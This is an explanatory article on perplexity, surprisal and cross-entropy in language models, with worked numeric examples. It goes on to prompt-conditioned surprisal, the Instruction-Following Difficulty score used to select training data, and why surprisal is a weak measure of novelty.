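# Perplexity, surprise and novelty in language models

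## Surprisal, entropy, cross-entropy and perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicted a piece of text. A language model is a program that reads the beginning of a text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. The lower the probabilities it gave to the words that did come next, the higher the perplexity. Speech-recognition researchers introduced the measure in 1977, and people who build language models still use it to compare them. Because improbable text is, in some sense, surprising, people have also read high perplexity as a sign that a text contains something new or something false. Whether they should depends on what perplexity measures, so this section defines the terms needed to explain it, starting with the probabilities.

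### How a model gives a probability to a whole text

A language model processes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, give an example with a three-word vocabulary, where a model might follow "banana banana banana" with "apple" at 0.1, "banana" at 0.6 and "orange" at 0.3. The probabilities always add up to 1, and in practice none is exactly zero.

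To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. To score an existing text, the program instead looks up the probability that the model gave to the actual token at each position. A model used this way is called the scoring model. It can score any text, including its own output, another model's output and human writing.

The probability of the whole text then follows from the chain rule of probability, which multiplies these next-token probabilities together:

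P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of computer speech recognition, called the words before a given word its "history". The rule is exact, but models have to approximate its factors. A long history is almost always unique, so a model can't simply count what followed it last time. Older models got round this by looking only at the last word or two, while current ones use thousands of tokens.

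### Surprisal, and an example in full

The probability of even a short paragraph is absurdly small, so it is easier to work with logarithms. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the scoring model gave it:

surprisal(t) = −log₂ P(t | what came before)

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, a token with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit, so a one-in-a-thousand token has about 10 bits. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding surprisals. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon (1948) gave this as one reason for measuring information with logarithms, since two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, even though the number of possible messages is squared.

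Now take a text of four tokens, "Rain fell all night", and suppose a scoring model gave them the following probabilities. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic clean.)

| Token | Probability, given what came before | Surprisal | Probability of the text so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| fell | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/8 |
| all | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/64 |
| night | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/512 |

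The total surprisal is 9 bits, and 2 to the power 9 is 512, which agrees with the last column. The mean is 9/4 = 2.25 bits per token. Perplexity undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = 2^(mean surprisal in bits) = 2^2.25 ≈ 4.8

People usually explain a perplexity of 4.8 by saying that the model is "as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.8 equal options". A model that had exactly k equally likely tokens to choose from at every position would give any four-token text the probability (1/k)⁴, which equals 1/512 when k is about 4.8. This figure is an average over the sentence, not the number of options the scoring model had at any position. It is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities 2, 4, 8 and 8, whose ordinary mean is 5.5.

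The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which a model gets when it gives every token in a text a probability of 1, and there is no upper limit. A model that always gave equal probability to each of the 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a perplexity of 100,000 on every text.

One unlikely token can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. If "night" had a probability of 1/1024 instead of 1/8, the surprisals would be 1, 2, 3 and 10 bits, the mean would rise to 4 bits and the perplexity to 16. A text with four tokens of 4 bits each also has a perplexity of 16, so a text with one startling word can have the same perplexity as a text that is mildly odd throughout.

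### Entropy: the surprisal to expect

Surprisal needs an outcome. Entropy is the surprisal to be expected on average before the outcome is known. It weights the surprisal of each possible outcome by its probability:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Shannon derived this formula from three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. It should change continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely outcomes, it should grow with their number. If a choice happens in two stages, the uncertainties of the stages, weighted by how often each one occurs, should add up to the uncertainty of the whole. He proved that only this formula meets all three, up to a choice of unit. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and for a given number of outcomes it is largest when all of them are equally likely.

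His worked example happens to use the same four numbers as the table above. A source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each letter independent of the last. Its entropy is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter,

whereas "Rain fell all night" averaged 2.25. The difference is in the weights. In a long text from Shannon's source, half of the letters are cheap A's. In a text in which each probability turns up exactly once, the expensive outcomes are over-represented. The text ABCD costs 2.25 bits per letter under this source, and AAAA costs only 1. So the mean surprisal of a short text can land on either side of the entropy even when the scoring model knows the source perfectly, and only over long texts does it settle down to 1.75.

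A distribution also has a perplexity, which is 2 raised to its entropy, or about 3.4 for this source. Perplexity depends on every probability in the distribution, but the best guess succeeds with the probability of the most likely outcome, so its success rate generally differs from 1/perplexity. For this source, 1/3.4 is about 0.29, but someone who always guesses A is right half the time. With two outcomes at 0.9 and 0.1, the perplexity is 1.38 and 1/1.38 is 0.72, but always guessing the likelier outcome succeeds 90% of the time.

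### Cross-entropy: why a perfect model still has surprisal left

In practice the scoring model and the source of the text are two different things. The cross-entropy is the average surprisal when outcomes come from a source P and the surprisals come from a model M:

H(P, M) = −Σ P log₂ M

Writing log₂ M as log₂ P − log₂ (P/M) splits it in two:

H(P, M) = −Σ P log₂ P + Σ P log₂ (P/M) = H(P) + D(P‖M)

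The first part of the cross-entropy is the source's entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the source, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the source's exactly. Three models of Shannon's four-letter source illustrate this.

| Model's probabilities for A, B, C, D | Cross-entropy | Source's entropy | Divergence | Perplexity |
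|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 (correct) | 1.75 bits | 1.75 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 (no idea) | 2 bits | 1.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 (confident and wrong) | 2.625 bits | 1.75 | 0.875 | 6.2 |

Even the correct model averages 1.75 bits of surprisal per letter. No model can average less, because this surprisal comes from chance in the source. Some surprise therefore indicates neither ignorance in the model nor news in the text.

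For real text, we can measure only the cross-entropy, not the entropy and divergence that add up to it. The true distribution of English is unknown, as *Information Capacity* (2025) notes, and a model can only approximate it. (Treating English as a random source is itself an idealisation, one that Shannon adopted knowingly.) Since the divergence is never negative, the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) used it this way in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*. They trained a model on 583 million words to predict each word from the previous two, tested it on the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American prose from 1961, and got 1.75 bits per character. (This equals the entropy of Shannon's toy source only by coincidence.) They required that the model be built without knowledge of the test text, since a model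 that gave that text a probability of 1 would imply that English has no entropy.

Newer models have lowered the figure. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) scored 925 Reddit stories with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and found a cross-entropy of 2.56 nats per token. A nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits, so this is 3.7 bits per token, or a perplexity of roughly 13. At three or four characters per token, that is about 1 bit per character.

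Comparing a model's entropy with its surprisal gives a partial check on how much of its cross-entropy comes from its own errors. The entropy of its distribution before each token is the average surprisal that would result if its probabilities were right. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) compared average entropy with average actual surprisal for four models on web text. With long contexts, the two agreed closely for three of the models. For the fourth, Qwen3 8B, the entropy was consistently lower, which means that its distributions were more confident than its results justified. A model close to the truth would show agreement, but Scheibner and colleagues point out that agreement has other possible explanations. A weather forecaster who predicts the long-run average every day is also well calibrated, but knows very little about tomorrow's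 weather.

### Surprisal as the length of a compressed file

Bits of surprisal are also bits of storage. For example, Shannon's four-letter source can be encoded with 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. Common letters get short codes, and each code is exactly as long as its letter's surprisal, so a long text averages 1.75 binary digits per letter. The text ABCD becomes 010110111, whose nine digits match the nine bits in the first table. Shannon proved that no code can average fewer digits per letter than the entropy, and that some code comes arbitrarily close to it.

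Real probabilities are rarely neat powers of 1/2, and arithmetic coding deals with that. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe the procedure. Start with the numbers between 0 and 1. Divide that interval into one slice for each token in the vocabulary, each as wide as the token's probability, and keep the slice that belongs to the token that occurred. Then divide that slice in the same way for the next token, and so on. For "Rain fell all night" the interval shrinks to a width of 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/64, then 1/512. Any number inside the last interval identifies the whole text, and writing one down takes about nine binary digits. In general the compressed length is the total surprisal plus a bit or two for the entire message, or, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives it,

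length ≈ Σ −log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The divergence is the number of extra bits per token that a sender uses when the code was designed for the wrong source. Delétang and colleagues add that developers minimise this same cross-entropy when they train a language model, so training a model to predict and training it to compress are the same task.

The ordinary compression program gzip reduced a billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 32.3% of their original size, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters reduced them to 8.9%. Tacconelli's *Nacrith* (2026) combined a much smaller language model with several simple predictors and compressed *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, a 152-kilobyte standard test file for compressors, to 0.918 bits per byte, about a third of what gzip needed. Models trained on web text have very likely seen both the book and Wikipedia before, which would violate Brown and colleagues'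 condition. The receiver also needs the model to decompress the file, which is short because the model already contains most of the information the file would otherwise have to include. When Delétang and colleagues counted the model's parameters as part of the file, Llama 2's 8.9% became 1,409%.

### Shannon's guessing game and Jelinek's speech tasks

Shannon's 1948 paper estimated the redundancy of English, the share of a text determined by the structure of the language, at about 50%, counting patterns up to eight letters long. His 1951 paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, used a person's guesses instead of letter statistics. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter. In one run, the subject had one guess per letter before learning the answer and got 89 of 129 right, with most mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another, the subject kept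 guessing each letter until correct, and 79 of 102 letters needed only one guess.

Shannon then imagined that the subject had an identical twin who guessed in exactly the same way. The twin could reconstruct the passage from just the list of how many guesses each letter took, which is mostly ones. The list is a compressed version of the text, and the twin serves the same purpose as the shared model in arithmetic coding. From the frequencies of first guesses, second guesses and so on, Shannon calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter with 100 letters of context, compared with 4.76 if the 26 letters and the space were independent and equally likely. He acknowledged considerable sampling error.

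Shannon's guessing game gave a range for the entropy of English because a guesser provides only a ranking, which does not determine the underlying probabilities. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes this point against later work that treats the guessing game and language modelling as the same exercise. A language model outputs probabilities, so its surprisal on a text can be computed directly, but the result is still only an upper bound on the entropy of English.

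The word "perplexity" came from speech recognition. A recogniser has to choose among the words that could have produced a stretch of sound, which is harder when there are more plausible candidates. In *Perplexity—a measure of the difficulty of speech recognition tasks*, Jelinek, Mercer, Bahl and Baker (1977) used counterexamples to show that neither vocabulary size nor the number of words the grammar allows at each point (the branching factor) reliably measures this difficulty. They proposed perplexity as a measure of "equivalent choice". Two of the tasks they listed had vocabularies of almost the same size, 1,000 and 1,011 words, but word perplexities of 21.1 and 6.4. A third task had a 250-word vocabulary and a perplexity of 7.7, so it was harder by this measure than the 1,011-word task.

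Jelinek and his colleagues already acknowledged in their abstract that perplexity has weaknesses of its own. They also used it slightly differently from how it is used today, to rate tasks that each had a grammar fixing what a speaker could say. Perplexity is now usually measured on text from people or another model, and the distribution of that text is unknown.

### A text and a scoring model together

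That change makes it easy to forget that perplexity depends on the scoring model as well as the text. The model supplies the probability in every formula above. Shannon's 1948 paper gives the example of a machine that calculates the digits of π, a sequence with no element of chance. A receiver who can run the same calculation needs no message, so each digit takes zero bits and the perplexity is 1. A receiver who knows only that the symbols are digits from 0 to 9 needs 3.3 bits for each one, which is a perplexity of 10.

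Trained models differ in the same way. Delétang and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text alone and then used it to compress pieces of photographs. The compressed files were more than twice the original size, because the model kept giving tiny probabilities to the bytes that occurred. Llama 2 compressed the same pieces to 53% of their original size. The gap between two models also varies with the text. *Real-Time Text Transmission via LLM-Based Entropy Coding over Fixed-Rate Channels* (2026) compares GPT-2 (2019) with the newer Llama 3.2 on five texts and finds that Llama 3.2 improves least on GPT-2 for texts that were already easy to predict. It compares them per character because the two models split text into tokens differently.

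Three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested agreed almost perfectly on web text when given more than a thousand characters of context, though they disagreed a good deal with fewer than a hundred. This may mean that good models are converging on a property of the text, but they could also agree because they were trained on much the same internet data. Scheibner and colleagues also found poetry much harder to predict than web pages, and they leave open whether this is because of the poems themselves or how much poetry the models were trained on.

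A perplexity score depends on both the text and the model that scores it. It also depends on how much context the model was given before the text's first token.

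## What a prompt changes in the perplexity of a response

A language model that has just read a question can usually predict the answer better than a model that starts with nothing. To measure how much better, a program scores the same response twice with the same scoring model. In one pass the model reads only the response, starting from a special token that marks the beginning of a text. In the other pass it reads the prompt and then the response, and the program adds up surprisal for the response's tokens alone. The two totals are

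S(R) = Σ −log₂ P(rᵢ | r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

S(R | Q) = Σ −log₂ P(rᵢ | Q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

where Q is the prompt, R is the response and r₁ to rₙ are its tokens. Dividing S(R | Q) by n and raising 2 to the result gives the conditional perplexity of the response. The prompt's own tokens count towards neither total, so a long or strange prompt doesn't raise the score by itself.

### The bits a prompt saves

The difference between the two totals is a standard quantity. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the probability that two things occur together with the probability they would have if they were unrelated:

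PMI(Q, R) = log₂ [ P(Q, R) / (P(Q) × P(R)) ]

By the chain rule, P(Q, R) = P(Q) × P(R | Q). P(Q) then cancels, which leaves

PMI(Q, R) = log₂ P(R | Q) − log₂ P(R) = S(R) − S(R | Q)

The pointwise mutual information of a prompt and a response is how much the prompt reduces the number of bits needed to predict the response. A compressed file of the response would be shorter by that many bits if the sender and receiver had both read the prompt. As *PromptNCE* (2026) explains, the pointwise version applies to one pair of texts, while mutual information is the average over all pairs.

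The definition treats the prompt and the response alike, so a response saves as many bits on its prompt as the prompt saves on the response. This puts a ceiling on the saving, because a prompt can't save more bits than it would itself cost to predict. If a question carries 30 bits, it can take at most 30 bits off a ten-token answer and at most 30 bits off a ten-page one. (The rule is exact for a single consistent probability distribution over pairs. Scoring models follow it only roughly, because the pass without the prompt treats the response as the opening of a document, and few documents open with an answer to a question that nobody can see.)

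The saving is negative when P(R | Q) is smaller than P(R), meaning the prompt makes the response less likely. For example, "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees" is more likely as the opening of a web page than as a reply to a question about a museum. With true probabilities, the saving can be negative for single pairs but not on average over all pairs, because extra context can't raise uncertainty on average. A scoring model's probabilities are only estimates, so its average saving can be negative too.

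### A worked example

Suppose someone asks, "When did the museum's east wing reopen?", and the response is "The east wing reopened on 3 May after repairs." The response is ten tokens long, counting the full stop. The numbers below are again invented, and they are rounded to whole bits.

| Token | Surprisal alone | Surprisal after the prompt | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| east | 9 | 0 | 9 |
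| wing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| reopened | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| on | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| May | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| after | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| repairs | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| . | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **15** | **25** |

Without the prompt, the 10-token response averages 4 bits per token, which is a perplexity of 16. With the prompt, it averages 1.5 bits per token, which is a conditional perplexity of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The prompt reduces the response's total surprisal by 25 bits, from 40 to 15.

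The large fall in perplexity, from 16 to 2.8, means that most of the response was predictable from the prompt. It doesn't measure how much the response told the reader. Nineteen of the 25 saved bits are in "east", "wing" and "reopened", which were more or less in the question already. The date, which is what the person wanted to know, has a surprisal of 8 bits with or without the prompt. That is about right for a date the model doesn't know, since picking one day out of 365 takes 8.5 bits. Anything new in the response would be in the 15 bits that the prompt did not save.

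Even those 15 bits have more than one source. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unknown*, identify four sources of entropy in a model's responses to a prompt: the prompt may leave things open, the model may be imperfect, the task itself may have a random outcome (such as a coin toss), and many different wordings may express the same answer. Under idealised assumptions, they prove that the entropy falls as the prompt includes more information relevant to the task. For example, a request for an email about a meeting leaves much less open if it gives the date, the room and the agenda. Randomness in the task and freedom of wording remain however good the prompt is. In their experiments, adding meaningful but unrelated material to a prompt made the responses more uncertain.

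All of these except the coin toss apply to the museum example. The scoring model had no information about the date, nobody had asked why the wing had closed, and "3 May" could just as well have been "May 3rd". A reader learns something from the date and perhaps from the repairs, but nothing from the date's format, although the format also adds bits to the response's surprisal.

### Four responses and their numbers

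Here are four possible ten-token replies to the museum question, again with invented numbers. The boilerplate is "Thank you for getting in touch with us today." The new fact is the response from the table above, and the off-topic reply is a line from a recipe.

| Response | Bits alone | Bits after the prompt | Bits saved | Perplexity alone | Conditional perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the prompt | 40 | 10 | 30 | 16 | 2.0 |
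| Boilerplate | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| New fact on the subject | 40 | 15 | 25 | 16 | 2.8 |
| Off-topic reply | 40 | 42 | −2 | 16 | 18.4 |

Conditional perplexity alone doesn't distinguish the copy from the boilerplate, since it is 2.0 for both. The boilerplate is easy to predict even without the prompt, while the copy is hard to predict without it. Most of the copy's remaining surprisal is at the start, before it is clear that the response is a copy.

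The number of bits saved also fails to distinguish some very different replies. It is large for both the copy, which adds nothing, and the new fact, which answers the question. It is close to zero for both the boilerplate, the most predictable reply in the table, and the recipe, the least predictable. Perplexity alone distinguishes the replies least well, because it is 16 for three of the four.

Together, the two totals separate all four cases, but only because the cases are so different. A scoring model with no information about which date is correct would give a true date and a false one the same pair of totals. A relevant but unexpected answer that shared no words with the question could get totals close to the recipe's.

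Researchers sometimes use the saving by itself as a measure of novelty. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) studies stories that a person and a language model write in turns. It defines the novelty of a turn as its average surprisal with the story so far as context, minus its average surprisal without that context. This is the saving with its sign reversed, which sensibly gives the lowest scores to the turns that the context does most to make predictable. Scores rise towards zero as the context helps less. But a turn can score near zero either because nothing in the story prepared the reader for it or because it is so ordinary that the model could predict it without the story.

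Short, common words cause a related problem, since the drop in their surprisal when the prompt is given has little to do with the content. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) computes the pointwise mutual information between a story's context and its continuation, and adds a version meant to reduce this bias. That version includes the surprisal without context only at tokens where the model is still quite uncertain after reading the context (entropy above 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits).

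### Instruction-Following Difficulty

The best-known use of the two scoring passes is choosing training data. After training a language model on a huge amount of raw text, developers usually train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, a stage called instruction tuning. These datasets contain a lot of repetition and some bad examples, so developers would like to train on a small, well-chosen part.

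Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, proposed to choose by a score they named Instruction-Following Difficulty, or IFD:

IFD(Q, A) = average surprisal of answer A given instruction Q / average surprisal of A alone

For the museum response this is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. A low score means that the instruction made the answer much easier to predict. Li and colleagues took a high score, which means that the instruction helped little, as a sign that the model still had something to learn about following that instruction. They divided by the surprisal of the answer alone because an answer can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the instruction, such as an awkward string of text. They reasoned that a model has already gained most of its knowledge from raw text, so instruction tuning only needs to teach it to follow instructions.

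A score above 1 means a negative saving. Li and colleagues expected this to be unusual, since context ought to make later tokens easier to predict. They discarded such pairs, assuming that the instruction and the answer did not match, and kept the highest scores from the rest. Selecting by IFD in this way does not pick out responses with new information. In the table above, it would discard the recipe, at 1.05, and rank the boilerplate first, at 0.83, ahead of the new fact, at 0.375, and the copy, at 0.25.

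The IFD score seemed to pick out useful training data. Li and colleagues briefly trained LLaMA-7B on 1,000 varied examples to introduce it to the task, had it score the whole dataset, and then trained a fresh copy on the top scorers. The dataset was Alpaca, which has 52,002 examples written by an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-4 judged the model trained on about 5% of Alpaca to be better than one trained on all of it. Three people who compared answers to 100 instructions preferred the 5% model 49 times and the full-data model 26 times, with 25 ties. On WizardLM, a more demanding dataset, the human result for a 10% selection was much closer, at 37 wins, 31 losses and 32 ties. Models trained on random selections of Alpaca did worse than the full-data model, and models trained on the examples with the lowest IFD scores did worst of all.

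The gains were still uneven. On a set of school science questions, the model trained on 5% of the Alpaca data scored higher than the model trained on all of it (53.9 against 42.7), but it scored lower on a broad test of academic knowledge (36.5 against 41.7).

### One name, two formulas

Later papers use the same name for a different calculation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, divide perplexities instead of average surprisals:

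IFD(Q, A) = conditional perplexity of A given Q / perplexity of A alone

For the museum response, the ratio of perplexities is 2.8 / 16, or about 0.18, while the original formula gives 0.375. The two versions always fall on the same side of 1, but they can rank responses in opposite orders. Suppose another ten-token response has a total surprisal of 10 bits alone and 3 bits after its prompt. It scores 0.3 by the original formula and 2^−0.7, or about 0.62, by the ratio of perplexities. The museum response therefore counts as harder than this one by the original formula, but as much easier by the ratio.

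The algebra explains the disagreement. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, rewrite the ratio of perplexities so that it depends only on the average saving per token. In bits, it is

2^(−PMI / n)

The ratio of average surprisals equals 1 − PMI / S(A), so it depends on the share of the answer's bits that the instruction saved. Saving 7 bits out of 10 gives a ratio of 0.3, even though 7 bits is a small amount.

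Both versions are still in use. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) selects examples for training models to write Verilog, a chip-description language. It divides average surprisals and discards every pair that scores 1 or more. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) does the same, then keeps the top tenth of what is left, about 1.75 million examples. For a sense of typical values, *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports a mean IFD of 0.64 for a set of instructions and 0.68 after refining them, and takes the rise as evidence that the rewriting had not simply made the tasks easier.

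*Superfiltering* tested whether a small scoring model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, could replace LLaMA2-7B, which is more than fifty times its size. Raw perplexities differed greatly between models, with stronger models giving lower values, but the IFD scores covered similar ranges. The two models also ranked the examples similarly, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.80 on three datasets (1 would mean identical rankings). They agreed less at the top of the list, which is the only part that selection uses. The top 5% picked with each model had between 24% and 42% of their examples in common.

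Fu and colleagues found that the instruction has little effect on the probability of many response tokens. If an answer mentions a "famous scientist" and the next token is "Albert", a model will then predict "Einstein" with or without the instruction. On a version of the Alpaca data with answers from GPT-4, the instruction barely changed the probability of about 22% of the response tokens when GPT-2 scored them, and about 28% when the newer Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B did. An answer made up entirely of such tokens would have an IFD of about 0.99 and rank near the top, even though the instruction barely affected it. In one of their examples, replacing the word "average" with "mean" in an instruction sharply lowered the score. They proposed counting only the tokens that the instruction affects most, and preferring examples whose scores stay stable under small disturbances.

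### Whether IFD keeps working

A good argument for the second scoring pass comes from Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. They had 20 different models write responses to the same instructions, trained five small models on each set, and asked which measurement would have predicted the ranking of the 20 "teachers" without any training. Plain conditional perplexity was poor at this, with an average rank correlation of 0.11 when GPT-2 did the scoring and 0.43 when the small model scored the responses for itself. Dividing by the perplexity of the response alone raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.84. So the same response surprisal became far more useful once the calculation allowed for how hard the text was to begin with. (A measure that combined a separate quality rating with the small model's surprisal did slightly better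 still, at 0.89.)

Choosing individual examples from a large and mixed collection is a harder test. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tried IFD and several similar methods on two large datasets, one with over a million examples, and found that nearly all struggled to beat random selection by a significant margin. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, had a similar result when they selected 10,000 examples at a time and averaged over seven tests.

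| Selection method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |

Picking the most surprising examples worked worst, and the results got worse as the pool grew, as one would expect if larger pools put more junk at the top of a perplexity ranking. IFD did well on one of the seven tests, where a model judges open-ended answers (45.9, against 18.4 for random selection), and badly on a test with short answers taken from a passage (57.9 against 83.5). Part of the reason may be that an instruction can lower the total surprise of an answer by only so many bits. The reduction per token therefore shrinks as the answer gets longer, which pushes the scores of long answers towards 1 and moves them up the ranking.

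Two papers from April 2026 give the most recent comparisons. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) used the ratio of perplexities (IFD) to select 10% of two datasets, then trained Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the selections. A language model compared their answers with those of models trained on all the data, using a scale where 1 means a draw and 2 means winning every time. The models trained on IFD selections scored between 1.19 and 1.29, so they won comfortably in all four settings. Han and Huang's own method did slightly better in three of the four.

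Han and Huang also ran IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Training on the full data gave the best score in all four settings. With Llama3.1-8B on the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, for example, the full data scored 48.8 and the subset selected by instruction-following difficulty (IFD) scored 42.3. Han and Huang conclude that this ability depends more on the amount of data than on its quality.

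They also measured how much each example, used as a demonstration in the prompt, helped the model with related examples. If a high IFD meant that an example had a lot to teach, ranking the examples by IFD and by helpfulness should give similar orders, but the rank correlations were only 0.39 and 0.26. (The paper's abstract describes the relation as negative, but the reported figures are positive.) The top 10% by IFD and the top 10% by helpfulness shared only 10% and 14% of their examples, and two random selections would share 10%.

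The other April comparison, *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), repeated each training run five times. With LLaMA3-8B, selecting 10,000 examples by IFD beat random selection by 2 to 6 points on all three datasets. With Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was between −0.6 and +1.7 points. Li, Wang and colleagues object to any score that rests on a single reference answer, because a high surprisal may only mean that the reference has a different format or tone from what the model would have written, as with "3 May" and "May 3rd". Together, the results suggest that IFD is a reasonable filter for small datasets and some models, and a poor one for very large, mixed datasets.

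### Choosing a prompt by mutual information

It is also possible to keep the task fixed and compare prompts. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, did this for prompt templates, which are fixed wordings with a slot for each new input. They wanted to pick the best template without knowing any right answers, and they chose the one with the highest mutual information between input and output:

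I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y | X) is the average entropy of the model's answer once it has read an input. H(Y) is the entropy of the answers when the probabilities are averaged over all inputs. Suppose the task is to say whether film reviews are positive, and there are two reviews, of which only review 1 is positive. Four templates might lead to these probabilities of the answer "positive":

| Template | Review 1 | Review 2 | H(Y) | H(Y given X) | Mutual information |
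|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Templates B and C both get zero mutual information, because the model confidently gives the same answer to every input with B and favors no answer with C. Templates A and D both score high because the model's answers are confident and change with the input, even though D gets both reviews wrong. Mutual information measures how far the input determines the answer, not whether the answer is correct. Sorensen and colleagues relied on large models being reasonably well calibrated, so that confident answers are more often right.

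That assumption held up well with the largest model they tried, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They wrote 20 templates for each of eight datasets. On average, the template with the highest mutual information got 90% of the way from the mean accuracy to the accuracy of the best template, and on three datasets it was the best one. The correlation between mutual information and accuracy across templates ranged from 0.33 to 0.92 depending on the dataset. The assumption was less dependable for smaller models. For one 2.7-billion-parameter model, the correlation was −0.5 on a set of yes-or-no questions. They warn that high mutual information does not necessarily mean high accuracy.

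Calculations like these need the model's probabilities. *PromptNCE* tests whether a language model can estimate pointwise mutual information when prompted for the relevant probabilities, and compares the estimates with values derived from human data.

### When the remaining bits are new information

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) measured the conditional perplexity of AI-generated ideas given the context or puzzle that prompted them. Four scoring models agreed closely, so the paper averaged their results into one score, but that score had little to no correlation with human judgments of how novel the ideas were.

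The remaining bits indicate new information only if the scoring model already knows the background. Otherwise they also include whatever the model doesn't know, even if every reader does. GPT-2, which dates from 2019, assigns low probability to names that became prominent later, even in a story that readers already know. If a better-informed model would have predicted part of a response, the remaining bits for that part don't indicate new information.

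The prompt can supply some of the missing background. If the museum's press release comes before the question, the 8 bits for the date should fall to almost zero. Checking a claim by scoring it with and without evidence relies on the same idea.

The response also must not be noise. Ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a surprise of about 166 bits under a model that gave every token an equal chance, and no prompt would lower it. Judged by the surprise that remains given the prompt, such a string would score higher than any answer a person could give about the museum. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures the surprise of each response given earlier responses to the same prompt. It guards against noise with a separate term for how plausible each response is given the prompt alone, so a single incoherent response pulls the whole set's score towards zero.

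## New to the context, new to the model and new to the world

When people say that a text contains new information, they may be comparing it with three different things. A statement is new to the context if the preceding text doesn't contain it, new to the model if the scoring model didn't learn it in training, and new to the world if nobody knew it before. Three short answers show how these come apart. (The surprisals are invented, except that picking one of the 88 constellations really does take about 6.5 bits.)

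| Question | Answer | New to the context | New to the model | New to the world | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | yes | no | no | 0.1 bits |
| What used to stand where the museum's east wing is now? | A tannery | yes | yes | no | 10 bits |
| Where in the sky is the comet that astronomers found yesterday? | Lyra | yes | yes | yes | 6.5 bits |

Canberra is common knowledge, but nobody in the conversation had mentioned it. The tannery has been on record since 1911, but only in a parish newsletter that nobody put online. The comet is a new discovery, but "Lyra" has a lower surprisal than "tannery" because there are fewer constellations than things that could have stood on a building site. If someone pastes the observatory's announcement into the prompt, the surprisal of "Lyra" falls to almost zero, even though the discovery is only a day old.

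Conditional perplexity comes closest to measuring novelty to the model, if what the model knows includes the text it has just read. "Canberra" was new to the context but had very low surprisal. The score combines both kinds of novelty because the model uses its parameters and the prompt together to calculate a single probability for each token. A low surprisal doesn't show whether training or the prompt made the token predictable, and a high one shows only that neither did. Scoring the response again without its prompt partly separates the two effects, but neither score uses any information about what people know. Discoveries get high scores mainly because they are missing from the training data.

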